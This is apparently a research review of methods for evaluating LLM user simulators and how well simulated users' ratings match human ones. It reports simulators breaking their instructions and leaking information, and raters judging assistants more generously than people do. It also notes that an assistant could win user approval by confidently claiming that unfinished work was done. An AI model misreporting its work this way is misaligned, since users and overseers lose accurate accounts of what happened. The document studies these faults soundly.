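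Turing-style tests replace the classifier with a judge, who decides which of two parties is the person. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that people often couldn't tell advanced language models from humans in conversation. The models did much worse without a prompt that gave them a persona, so the result applies to a model together with its prompt. A model can also be too convincing. If judges pick the simulator over the real person 70% of the time, it fits their idea of how people write better than people do. A rate of 50% would indicate a closer match to real people.

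Turing-like tests may become less useful as models improve. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 judgments from 1,916 people and 10 AI judges on tasks that included conversation, word association and describing images. A simulator could pass for human in such a test and still behave unlike a person, for example by never forgetting an instruction or never giving up on a bad assistant.

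Language models can judge many more messages than people can. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives a user's earlier behaviour, the current conversation and two replies in random order, one real and one simulated. It uses a seven-point scale to judge which one the user wrote, considering the user's immediate aim, broader goal and style.

The judges need checking as well. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) had a model judge separately score 998 real messages and a language model's reconstruction of each one. The real messages averaged 4.07 for likeness to a user, and the reconstructions averaged 2.94. The real message scored higher in 63.2% of pairs, the two tied in 24.9%, and the reconstruction scored higher in 11.8%. With ties broken at random, the judge would pick the real message about 76% of the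 time. That is accurate enough for comparing averages over hundreds of messages, but not for relying on a single judgment.

### Predicting what people wrote

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers can therefore measure how well it predicts messages that people really wrote. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, the paper that introduced UserLM-8B, used a standard measure called perplexity:

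Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

N is the number of tokens in the real messages, and P is the probability the model gave to each token after seeing everything before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better. UserLM-8B had a perplexity of 7.4 on PRISM, a collection of 8,011 real conversations it had not trained on. Llama 3 8B, an assistant model of the same size, had a perplexity of 36.3. Both received a short summary of the user's goal.

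Perplexity measures how much probability a model gives to what people write, so it barely penalizes a model for also writing things people wouldn't. For example, a simulator might pose as a customer service agent in 10% of its messages and otherwise write exactly as people do. It would then give every real message 90% of the correct probability. Over a 20-token message, this raises perplexity by only 0.5%, although the mistake could ruin 10% or more of conversations.

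The test also gives the model the real conversation up to each message. But when the model plays a user, it has to continue from its own earlier messages, so one odd message can lead to others. Researchers also need the model's probabilities, which companies often keep private. Naous and colleagues compared perplexity among open models but reported none for GPT-4o.

### Comparing the whole range of behaviour

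A simulator can match the average user without reproducing the range of users. Suppose half of all customers write four words per message and half write 20. A simulator that always writes 12 matches the average and gets a Dice score of 100, but an assistant that misunderstands four-word messages would do well in every simulated test. The USI counts very short messages and measures how much length varies within a conversation, but it doesn't measure how much users differ from one another. More generally, Liu and colleagues argue that most measures of realism are coarse and don't go beyond single conversations.

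*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares the overall mix of behaviours among real users with the mix among simulated ones. The researchers took 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals with a new assistant. A language model described each user's behaviour, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to the assistant. The researchers then turned these descriptions into vectors and sorted them into 500 groups of similar behaviour.

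They then compared the share of real conversations in each group c, P(c), with the share of simulated ones, Q(c), using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) × log(P(c) / Q(c))

This measure is large when behaviour that is common among people is rare in simulation. If 20% of people but only 2% of simulated users are terse, that group alone adds 0.2 × ln 10 ≈ 0.46. Swapping P and Q makes it large when simulated users do things people rarely do. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence combines the two versions by comparing each mix with the average of both, and is 0 when the mixes are identical.

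The JS divergence between two sets of real users with similar goals was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The closest simulators' divergence from real users was 0.246 for coding (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 0.411 for writing (UserLM-8B). A simple classifier using the same vectors distinguished real users from simulated ones with 90.9 to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator. In coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for alternatives and rejected proposed solutions about as often as people did. But it rarely produced terse, businesslike or commanding users, and too often produced enthusiastic ones who greeted and thanked the assistant.

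To check the groups, Mehri and colleagues showed 15 people 25 sets of three descriptions, two from one group and one from another, and asked which didn't belong. People chose correctly 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The ranking of simulators also stayed mostly the same when the researchers changed how they made or grouped the vectors. So the groups are meaningful to readers, but the study didn't test whether the language model had described the conversations accurately, or whether simulators with a lower divergence are better at predicting an assistant's success.

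The size of the gap depends on those descriptions. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw messages instead, every simulator seemed close to people. They think this comparison mainly picks up shared topics and vocabulary, which is plausible because the real and simulated users had the same goals. Part of the gap may also come from the difference in assistants, since the real users talked to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to the newer Qwen3.5-122B.

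Seven simulators appear in both this study and the one by Zhou and colleagues, and the two measures rank them very differently:

| Simulator | USI (higher is closer to people) | JS, coding (lower is closer) | JS, writing (lower is closer) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-oss-120B | 67.8 | 0.343 | 0.537 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.6 | 0.469 | 0.615 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.2 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.4 | 0.334 | 0.533 |
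| UserLM-8B | 62.0 | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 46.9 | 0.247 | 0.531 |

The orders tend to be reversed, with a rank correlation of about −0.7 for both coding and writing, where −1 would be a complete reversal. With only seven simulators, this could be due to chance, and the tasks differ as well as the measures. Still, the USI from customer service is not a reliable way to pick a good simulator of people who want help with code.

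### The disagreement over UserLM-8B

UserLM-8B learned from real people's messages, and it does well on its makers' tests. Naous and colleagues compared it with GPT-4o and, where they could, with people:

| Test | People | UserLM-8B | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variety of words across opening messages | 94.0 | 94.6 | 74.4 |
| Word overlap with the stated goal (lower is better) | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.7 |
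| Rated as human by an AI-text detector | 90.2 | 80.2 | 3.3 |
| Ending the conversation when the person did (F1) | – | 63.5 | 1.4 |
| Not answering its own question for the assistant | – | 94.0 | 38.9 |
| Refusing to be diverted from its goal | – | 94.7 | 71.0 |

On the USI, however, UserLM-8B scores 62.0 and GPT-4o scores 71.2. The information part accounts for 5.6 points of that 9.2-point gap, and clarification accounts for another 3.0. The two models are about equally unlike people in style, and UserLM-8B does better on error reaction.

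Zhou and colleagues blame poor instruction-following, and UserLM-8B's training makes this plausible. Naous and colleagues trained it on brief summaries of users' goals, leaving out the details so that it would choose its own words. τ-bench gives it a long instruction in which every detail matters. In Naous and colleagues' coding and maths tests, UserLM-8B also added its own demands at a rate of 43.8%, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o. For example, it asked for a function to be called "rabbit". A real programmer might well ask for something like that, but a τ-bench customer who adds a request will usually fail the task.

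Another possible explanation is that UserLM-8B imitates different people from those the USI compares it with. Its training messages came from WildChat users with their own reasons for writing, while the human standard in the USI came from paid participants acting out a script. UserLM-8B could imitate the first group well and the second poorly. This fits the finding by Mehri and colleagues that UserLM-8B was the simulator closest to WildChat users on writing tasks. But they warn that its training data overlapped with their test data, which may have given it an advantage.

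The tests may also be at fault. The USI's information score, where UserLM-8B falls furthest behind GPT-4o, depends partly on a rough count of identifiers. The makers' tests also have gaps. The detector's developers may have trained it mainly to recognise assistants' text, so it could miss text from a model trained to write like a user. The test of whether a simulator keeps to its role checks only whether it answers its own multiple-choice question when the assistant asks for help, so it wouldn't catch the opening messages in which UserLM-8B introduced itself as a customer service agent.

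Naous and colleagues also take a lower score for the assistant as a sign that the simulated user is realistic. GPT-4o, as the assistant, scored 74.6 when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4 when UserLM-8B did. Without results from people doing the same tasks, we can't know which score is closer to the one the assistant would get with human users.

Instruction-following and the difference in tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. HumanLM-opinion, another fine-tuned simulator, shows the same pattern more strongly. It nearly tied for first on coding in the study by Mehri and colleagues but came last on the USI. Mehri and colleagues raise no concern about overlapping data for this simulator. A direct test would give people, UserLM-8B and GPT-4o the same tasks twice, once with a one-sentence goal and once with a full τ-bench instruction. If instruction-following is the main problem, UserLM-8B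 should fall behind GPT-4o only with the full instruction.

### Likeness with one assistant and with another

Developers usually want to test a new assistant, but the human data come from an old one. Suppose the old assistant asks one question at a time and people give three-word answers. A simulator that always writes three words matches the length of those answers perfectly. If the new assistant asks five questions at once, people will write more, but the same simulator will leave most of the questions unanswered.

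As a partial check, Zhou and colleagues replaced the assistant, GPT-5.2, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and reran five of the simulators. The USI ranking stayed the same except that GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini swapped places. They take this as evidence that the index reflects lasting properties of a simulator. But individual parts of the index changed a lot. Gemini 2.0 Flash's style score rose from 51.6 to 71.6, and GPT-3.5-turbo's ECE fell from 0.339 to 0.105.

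No people talked to the second assistant, so the comparison was still with people who had talked to GPT-5.2. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have changed its style just as people would have, which would make its higher score meaningless, or people may have kept writing as before. Finding out requires human conversations with both assistants. The clothes-shopping study by Meshi and colleagues included such conversations, so it could test whether simulators given only people's conversations with the good assistant would respond to the bad one as people did.

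## Do simulated users rate and rank assistants as people would?

Simulated users mostly agree with people about which assistants are clearly better or worse. They are much less reliable when the assistants are similar in quality, and poor at predicting which assistant a particular person will prefer. Language models also tend to rate an assistant's manner more generously than people do. The two τ-bench studies each tested only one assistant with people, so the evidence on rankings comes from other settings, such as tutoring, writing and emotional support.

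### Wrong scores, right order

As the earlier example of three assistants showed, a simulator that misjudges every assistant by the same amount still ranks them correctly. A second invented example, with ratings out of 10, shows how to measure such agreement:

| Assistant | People | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8.0 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| B | 7.5 | 9.0 | 8.6 |
| C | 6.0 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
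| D | 5.0 | 6.5 | 6.4 |

Simulator X rates every assistant 1.5 points higher than people do, so it ranks them in the same order. Simulator Y's ratings are closer to people's for every assistant, but it overrates B by 0.9 points more than it does A. People rate A only half a point above B, so Y ranks B above A. It also ranks D above C for the same reason.

Rank correlation expresses this kind of agreement as a number between −1 (opposite orders) and 1 (the same order). Spearman's ρ uses the difference, d, between each assistant's positions in the two rankings of n assistants:

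ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

With simulator Y, all four assistants move by one place, so ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. Kendall's τ (unrelated to τ-bench) is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Simulator Y gets four of the six pairs right, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Because ρ and τ give different values for the same ranking, they can't be compared directly. Pearson's r, the ordinary correlation, uses the ratings themselves. It is 0.88 for simulator Y because the simulator still rates A and B well above C and D.

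Changing the simulator can shift assistants' scores a lot without changing their order much. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports τ²-bench results for four assistants with three simulators. One of the assistants, GLM-4.5-Air, scored 57.0 on the retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 4 simulated the customer and 80.7 when Claude Sonnet 5 did. Every assistant scored highest with Sonnet 5 in every domain, and the order on the technical-support tasks was the same with all three simulators. This shows only that the simulators produce similar rankings, which could all be wrong.

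### Tutoring and writing

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated results with people's ratings of nine assistants. The ratings came from 107 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who had 909 conversations, 450 about a maths problem and 459 about writing a document. Participants chose their own problem or topic, and those writing a document first answered at least six questions about what they wanted to say. The conversations took more than 20 minutes on average. Afterwards, participants rated the interaction from 1 to 10 and either submitted an answer to the maths problem or rated the finished document.

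GPT-4o then read each conversation and wrote a profile of the user. A maths profile could list concepts the student knew well or struggled with, and a writing profile could include the user's preferred tone or greeting. Profiles could also describe writing style, such as grammar mistakes, and interaction style, such as how often the user asked for clarification. GPT-4o played the user with or without such a profile. A separate copy of GPT-4o, rather than the one playing the user, read the conversation and rated the assistant on the same ten-point scale.

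Dou and colleagues calculated Spearman's ρ at three levels. The profile columns show the version they judged best for each task, which was interaction style alone for maths and the full profile for writing.

| What is being compared | Number compared | Maths, no profile | Maths, profile | Writing, no profile | Writing, profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single conversations | 427 maths, 459 writing | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
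| Each assistant on each difficulty level or document type | 27 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Assistants overall | 9 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Their main results, 0.77 and 0.70, come from the middle row, but a developer choosing between assistants needs the last row. In maths, the simulator ranked the nine assistants almost as people did, even without a profile. In writing, the agreement was weak, with a correlation of 0.37, and the estimate is very uncertain. With only nine assistants, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 0.8.

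People's own ratings explain much of the difference. In maths, the assistants' average ratings ranged from 5.61 to 8.41. In writing, seven of the nine averaged between 8.45 and 8.82, while two small Phi-3 models averaged 7.45 and 5.92. With only 51 conversations per assistant, the order of the top seven in people's ratings is probably largely due to chance, so a simulator can't be expected to reproduce it. Pearson's r across all nine writing assistants was 0.93, presumably because the simulated ratings also put the Phi-3 models well below the rest. The simulator did better on the finished documents, where the full profile raised ρ across the nine assistants from 0.57 to 0.90.

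The low correlations for single conversations also partly reflect disagreement among people. Dou and colleagues found 34 pairs of participants who had worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant. In 56% of these pairs, the two ratings differed by more than a point.

Comparing GPT-4o's ratings of real and simulated conversations gives an estimate of how much of the error comes from the simulated user and how much from the rater. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, its correlation with people's ratings at the middle level was 0.83 for maths and 0.89 for writing. Replacing the person with a simulated user lowered these figures to 0.77 and 0.70. The drop was small in maths and larger in writing, where the user has to supply ideas and preferences.

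The middle-level correlations may overstate how well the simulator agrees with people, partly because they mix differences between assistants with differences between tasks. If people and GPT-4o both give lower ratings on harder problems, the correlation rises even if they disagree about the assistants. *KnowSim* followed a similar method but removed differences between levels first, and its correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.49, depending on the measure. Its tasks and measures also differed, so this adjustment may explain only part of the gap.

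Second, the profiles came from the conversations the simulator was supposed to predict. A student who got poor help may have sounded frustrated or unsure, and the profile could record this as part of the student's character. The simulated student would then sound frustrated with the same assistant, and the rater might give that assistant a lower rating. Some of the improvement from profiles could come from these clues about the original assistant, which a developer testing a new assistant wouldn't have.

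### Eighteen assistants, nine with human ratings

Dou and colleagues then ranked 18 assistants by simulation alone, using the same problems, topics and profiles for each. GPT-5 came first overall. But people had rated only nine assistants, all from 2024 or earlier, and none of them was GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ranking of the newer assistants therefore depends on the assumption that the simulator's errors are about the same for assistants that people rated and those they didn't.

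The scores are also very close. In maths, GPT-5's interaction rating was 8.89 and GPT-4.1's was 8.87. In writing, 17 of the 18 assistants scored between 8.82 and 9.10, and the other, a Phi-3 model, scored 5.57. The human data support the conclusion that the Phi-3 model is worse, but they provide almost no evidence that the simulator can rank the other 17 correctly.

A conversation with a human user cost $5.33 in maths and $6.50 in writing, while a simulated one cost about $0.10. A developer could use the simulation to drop the weakest assistants, then pay people to compare the rest.

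### The group's favourite and the individual's

Simulated users can also rank assistants correctly overall while getting most individuals' preferences wrong. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four assistants side by side and rank them. The assistants were an ordinary Llama model, a version told about the user in its prompt, and two versions trained on people's preferences. GPT-4o then played each participant, using their demographic details and their own description of their values. It held its own conversations with the four assistants before ranking them.

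Across all the rankings, the simulated users put the four assistants in the same order as people did, and the assistants' estimated strengths were almost perfectly correlated between the two groups (r = 0.98). For individual rankings, the average Kendall's τ was only 0.11, which means that a simulated user and the matching person agreed on about 56% of pairs of assistants, compared with 50% for guessing. The simulated user picked the person's favourite 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

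People are not perfectly consistent either. Kirk and colleagues turned each participant's separate ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person gave. The average τ was 0.57, and the favourites matched 69% of the time. This is a demanding standard because it compares each person with themselves after the same conversations. The simulated users were far below it even when GPT-4o ranked the participants' own conversations (τ = 0.22).

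Such weak individual predictions can produce the right overall order through averaging. If each simulated ranking is slightly better than chance and its errors are unrelated to those in other rankings, the errors cancel out over more than 1,800 rankings. Errors that all simulated users share don't cancel out. For example, the simulated users ranked the assistant listed first as best 45% of the time and the one listed last only 7% of the time. People's choices were more even, between 23% and 29% for each position. Kirk and colleagues had randomised the order, so this bias affected all four assistants equally. With a fixed order, the first assistant would have had a large advantage.

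Two simulators can share a bias, and their agreement can then make them look more reliable than they are. *EIBench* (2026) tests how assistants handle emotional situations. Its two simulators came from different model families, and their rankings agreed closely (ρ = 0.93). Each agreed less well with a ranking based on people's choices between pairs of assistants (0.82 and 0.70). The simulators and people disagreed mainly about a few assistants. Sampled conversations suggested that how an assistant positioned itself, for example whether it said "let's figure this out together", affected people's choices more than the simulators' rankings.

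### Does a more lifelike simulator rank better?

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Zhou and colleagues who ran the τ-bench study, tested this with six simulators and nine assistants in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They took the tasks from 351 real sessions in which people had asked for things such as web apps, games and design work. For the human ranking, they used about 1,000 other real sessions per assistant, with a language model labelling users' reactions. An assistant gained points when a user accepted its work or stopped, and lost points when a user corrected or rejected it.

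The simulator from *SimulatorArena* ranked the nine assistants most accurately, putting 30 of the 36 pairs in the right order (Kendall's τ of 0.67). A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 got only 26 pairs right (τ of 0.44). Yet the Sonnet 5 simulator was more like real users, scoring 87 against 79 out of 100 for its overall pattern of behaviour and 83 against 74 for keeping to each user's goals, requirements and manner. With so few assistants, the four-pair difference could be chance, but being more like real users didn't guarantee a better ranking.

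The human standard is flawed here because it treats every user who stops as satisfied, which rewards assistants whose users give up. If people abandon bad assistants more often than simulated users do, those assistants could place too high in the human ranking and make a good simulator look inaccurate.

One pair of their simulated conversations shows how a ranking can go wrong. A simulated user asked for a name, description, logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One assistant created both images, while the other only gave instructions for generating them with a different program. The simulated user called both results "perfect". If simulated users are equally satisfied with both, their ratings won't rank the assistant that did the job above the one that didn't.

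Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also told a simulator to excuse one assistant's errors and give it warmer feedback. This changed the assistant's rank, but none of the four earlier sets of measures they tested, including those from *SimulatorArena* and the τ-bench study, detected the bias. Most of those measures assess whether messages and behaviour seem human, and a simulator can seem human while rating assistants unfairly.

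### Kinder about manners, stricter about results

In the τ-bench study, Zhou and colleagues looked closely at the ratings given by GPT-5.1, whose overall agreement with people was about average for the models they tested. It rated the assistant much more favourably than people did on most questions about the experience:

| Question | Possible answers | GPT-5.1's average minus people's |
| --- | --- | --- |
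| Does the assistant feel human-like? | 3 | +1.11 |
| Would you use it again? | 5 | +0.83 |
| Did it complete the task? | 5 | −0.15 |

The first gap is more than half the length of the scale, which runs from "no" through "partially" to "yes", so people's average must have been below "partially". GPT-5.1 may judge the assistant's text as fluent and polite, while people also notice the repeated questions and the waiting. On task success, GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people.

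A developer who reported only GPT-5.1's ratings would greatly overestimate how much people would enjoy using the assistant. The ranking of assistants could still be right if GPT-5.1 overrated them all by the same amount, but it could be wrong if GPT-5.1 overrated some more than others, such as those that give long answers or belong to its own model family. The study can't show which is the case, because people rated only one assistant.

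Simulated users' ratings can be useful for comparisons in other settings. *InterviewPlayground* (2026), which tests AI systems that interview people, found strong correlations between simulated and human studies on 10 of its 12 measures (r between 0.74 and 1). But it warns against evaluating subjective experiences without human data.

### When the reward and the customer disagree

Rankings on τ-bench usually depend on the reward, not on ratings. Zhou and colleagues compared the reward with participants' judgement in all 495 human conversations. Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful. The reward was 1 in 63.6% of conversations, so it disagreed with participants' judgement in roughly 230 of the 495, or nearly half.

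Participants were no more likely to call a conversation successful when it had earned the reward (67% at most) than when it hadn't (70.6%), assuming both figures treat partial success the same way. Their ratings of efficiency, human likeness and overall performance were also nearly the same for both groups of conversations.

The reward may still be right, because the database check can detect errors that users miss. Suppose a customer asks for a refund to PayPal, and the assistant confirms it but enters a credit card instead. The check detects the error at once, but the customer leaves satisfied and discovers it a week later. Participants had even less chance of discovering such errors, because no refund arrived. If users' judgement were the only standard, an assistant could do well by confidently saying that everything was done, even if it wasn't.

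In other cases, the customer's judgment is reasonable. The answer key may be faulty, or the customer may have accepted an alternative that the key doesn't allow. The reward also ignores how many times the assistant asked for the same information before it got the order right.

Refusals are different because the reward and the participant's judgment can conflict and both be right. If a customer wants a refund that the policy forbids, a correct refusal earns the reward, but the customer doesn't get the refund. Of the conversations that participants marked in the questionnaire as policy refusals, 81% had a reward of 1. Such refusals account for some of the apparent disagreement, which is a good reason to report refusals separately from completed tasks.

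Someone who could see both the conversations and the database could settle most of the remaining cases by sorting them into hidden errors, faulty answer keys and acceptable alternatives. This would be a modest amount of work, since there are about 230 conversations. Until someone does it, neither the reward nor the customer's opinion is a safe standard on its own.

The reward can also hide faults in the simulated user. *UserProxyBench* found that the simulated user broke its instructions in 24.4% of the conversations that earned the reward, most often by giving information before the assistant had asked. In successful conversations, this saved the assistant about one tool call on average, so the assistant earned the same reward for an easier task.

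### Shoppers and their simulated counterparts

The most favourable evidence on ratings comes from online shopping. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to do two tasks each with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, such as finding an ergonomic chair or a waterproof hiking jacket, and to fill in a questionnaire. The researchers then used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to simulate each person. The simulated shoppers did the same tasks on the real website and filled in the same questionnaire.

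People and their counterparts sent Rufus about the same number of messages per task (1.9 and 2.1). Their ratings did not differ significantly on how well Rufus matched the request, how coherent, enjoyable and helpful it was, or how much they trusted it. With only 40 people, the study could have missed moderate differences, but there was no sign of one as large as GPT-5.1's error on human likeness. The counterparts rated their satisfaction with the product they chose lower than people did (3.97 against 4.5 out of 5), so simulated users don't always give higher ratings.

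Sun and colleagues also report close agreement on whether to buy something, with an F1 score of 0.9 out of 1. This is weak evidence because every participant bought something, so a program that always bought would have scored 1.

The ratings may also be similar partly because each counterpart was built using records of how the person had used Rufus and the feedback they gave afterwards, along with their demographic details, shopping habits and personality. Building the counterparts before people had tried Rufus would be a fairer test. The paper also contradicts itself on whether people or their counterparts more strongly preferred Rufus to ordinary search, so that result is unusable.

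The counterparts were much less like people in their choices and complaints. They picked the same product as their human in only 1.3% of cases, and looked at more of the recommended items than people did. People complained that Rufus had assumed the wrong gender when suggesting clothes, and that it showed fewer options than an ordinary search. The counterparts mostly praised how well Rufus organised its recommendations and rarely mentioned a problem, so their comments alone would have given a designer little idea what to fix.

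## What changes when the simulator and the assistant come from the same model family?

A simulator from the same model family as the assistant could distort a test in several ways, but experiments have found no consistent effect on success rates. Same-family pairs did slightly better than expected in one comparison and worse in another, and both comparisons were small and had no human participants. The evidence is stronger from other tasks, where language models tend to make the same mistakes as others in their family, and some overrate their own text.

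The simulator and the assistant often come from the same family. Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o with customers played by GPT-4, and Barres and colleagues reviewed conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both parts. Such pairs are hard to avoid in a benchmark that covers many models. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a benchmark for longer conversations, requires the simulator, the judge and the assistant to come from different families. But in its experiments Gemini 3.1 Pro is both the simulator and the main judge, and two of the 17 assistants are Gemini models. A further check keeps the same simulator but replaces the judge with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is also one of the 17 assistants.

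### Three ways kinship could distort a test

Models trained on similar text may interpret an ambiguous message the same way. Suppose a customer has ordered two lamps and wants to return one and exchange the other. The assistant writes, "I'll refund the lamp and swap the other one for black. Shall I go ahead?" A person may have the wrong lamp in mind when they say yes, or may have to ask which is which. A simulator from the assistant's model family may guess correctly, because it would have phrased the message the same way. The assistant would then succeed more often with the simulator than with people.

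Shared habits can make test scores misleading, as an experiment with the video game Overcooked showed. Two players must cook and deliver soup in a small kitchen without getting in each other's way. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found that programs trained with copies of themselves scored very well together but much worse with people, because they had come to rely on a partner who moved as they did. Programs trained with an imitation of human play did better with people. The comparison with language models is loose, since the game-playing programs had practised together, while a simulator and an assistant from one family may share only their data and training methods.

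A related simulator may also miss an error that it would make itself. Suppose the simulator plays a traveller who wants to leave after 11 a.m., and the assistant offers a flight at 12:15 a.m., calling it "just after noon". A simulator prone to the same confusion would accept the flight.

The effect on the score depends on who decides whether the conversation succeeded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant makes a false statement like this in 40 of every 100 conversations and that the other 60 succeed. Users who notice the error object, and the assistant fixes it half the time. Users who don't notice get the wrong booking but believe everything went well.

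| User | Notices the false statement | Conversations that pass a database check | Conversations the user calls successful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Unrelated simulator | 40% | 68% | 92% |
| Related simulator | 20% | 64% | 96% |

Human users catch 20 of the 40 errors and the assistant fixes ten of them, so 70 conversations pass the database check. The related simulator detects only eight errors and the assistant fixes four, so 64 pass. Compared with human users, the related simulator therefore makes the assistant look six points worse on the database check but six points better in the user's opinion.

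Finally, a simulator that also rates the assistant may give higher scores to prose that resembles its own. This can't directly change a reward that comes from a database, but convincing wording from the assistant might lead the simulator to approve a bad proposal sooner.

These effects can cancel out. A shared reading of ambiguous messages raises the success rate and shared blind spots lower it, so a simulator from the same family as the assistant could give an accurate score even though both effects distort it.

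### Why one assistant isn't enough

Seshadri and colleagues ran τ-bench's 115 retail tasks three times with each of four simulators. GPT-4o was always the assistant.

| Simulator | Average success rate | Standard deviation over three runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

GPT-4o scored higher with two of the three unrelated simulators than with itself as the simulator, in one case by eight points. Any benefit from sharing a model family was therefore too small to outweigh the other differences between simulators.

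But a shared model family could still provide a benefit, because GPT-4o may be a difficult customer for every assistant. If an unrelated assistant of the same quality had succeeded with it only 60% of the time, GPT-4o's 67.8% would include a benefit of about eight points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be an easy customer for every assistant, and Seshadri and colleagues add that they can't separate the effect of its greater ability from that of possibly having seen the benchmark during training.

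They also suggest that related models may give more stable results, because GPT-4o's scores varied least between runs. Three runs are too few to show this. If GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were equally variable, a difference this large between their standard deviations would turn up by chance nearly one time in four.

Zhou and colleagues used a second assistant, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the rerun described earlier. The simulator ranking hardly changed, but it measures likeness to people, so it gives little evidence on whether Gemini succeeds more often with Gemini customers. The rerun does allow a rough check on whether simulators behave differently with an assistant from their own family. When Gemini replaced GPT-5.2 as the assistant, the two Gemini simulators' User-Sim Index (USI) scores rose by 4.4 and 4.2 points. Two of the three GPT simulators' scores rose by 3.4 points and the third fell by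 0.7. The differences are small, and each simulator had only one run with the new assistant.

The rerun also can't show whether Gemini simulators rate a Gemini assistant more generously. The rating part of the index is identical to the decimal for both assistants, which suggests that Zhou and colleagues reused it from the first experiment.

### Telling kinship apart from an easy customer

To separate the two, researchers can test at least two assistants with at least two simulators on the same tasks. Call the assistants A and B, and the simulators from their families a and b. Let Y(A, b) be A's success rate with simulator b, and so on. The effect of kinship appears in what statisticians call the interaction:

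Interaction = [Y(A, a) − Y(A, b)] − [Y(B, a) − Y(B, b)]

The first bracket is how much better A does with the simulator from its own family, a, than with the other simulator. Some of that difference may arise because simulator a is easier to satisfy, but B would benefit from this too, so subtracting the second bracket removes it. The result is the sum of the bonuses the two assistants get from being paired with their own family's simulator, and half of it is the average bonus.

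In this invented example, simulator a adds eight points to the success rate with people, b adds six, and kinship adds another six:

| Assistant | Simulator a | Simulator b | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 78% | 70% | 64% |
| B | 68% | 72% | 60% |

The interaction is (78 − 70) − (68 − 72) = 12 points, so the average same-family bonus is six points. A is four points better than B with people, but ten points better with simulator a and two points worse with simulator b. Averaging over both simulators gives 74% for A and 70% for B. This restores the four-point lead because the two bonuses are equal, although both rates are still ten points too high. If only family A had a bonus, averaging would only halve the distortion in the lead.

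Researchers can detect the interaction without testing people, because subtracting each assistant's success rate with people from both of its simulated rates leaves the interaction at 12. To find out whether a simulator is less accurate when it shares a model family with the assistant, they need human results for comparison. A related pair might score higher than an unrelated one and be closer to the human result, for instance if unrelated simulators misunderstand the assistant more often than people do.

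The experiment needs many conversations because the interaction is calculated from four success rates, each with its own chance error. With rates near 70% and 500 conversations for each pair, about three runs of all 165 τ-bench tasks, the interaction's standard error is roughly four points. That would be enough to detect an interaction of 12 points but not one of five. Including several models from each family would also help, since a model may behave differently when talking to itself than when talking to a smaller or older model from the same family.

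### Two crossed comparisons without people

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, tested three assistants with users from the same three families. The 38 tasks were consultations in fields such as law, finance and data analysis, in which the simulated user has a hidden aim and the assistant has to ask about it. The model that played the user also judged the result. The scores below are the share of tasks on which the assistant passed all three attempts:

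| User and judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as assistant | Gemini 3.1 Pro as assistant | GPT-5.4 as assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 65.8% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.2% | 57.9% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 34.2% | 47.4% |

Claude was the top-scoring assistant whether Claude, GPT-5.4 or Gemini played the user and judge. Ye and colleagues argue that a bias towards Claude would make its lead largest when Claude played those roles. They found no sign of such a bias, because Claude led the runner-up by 2.6 points with Claude as user and judge, 2.6 with GPT-5.4 and 5.3 with Gemini.

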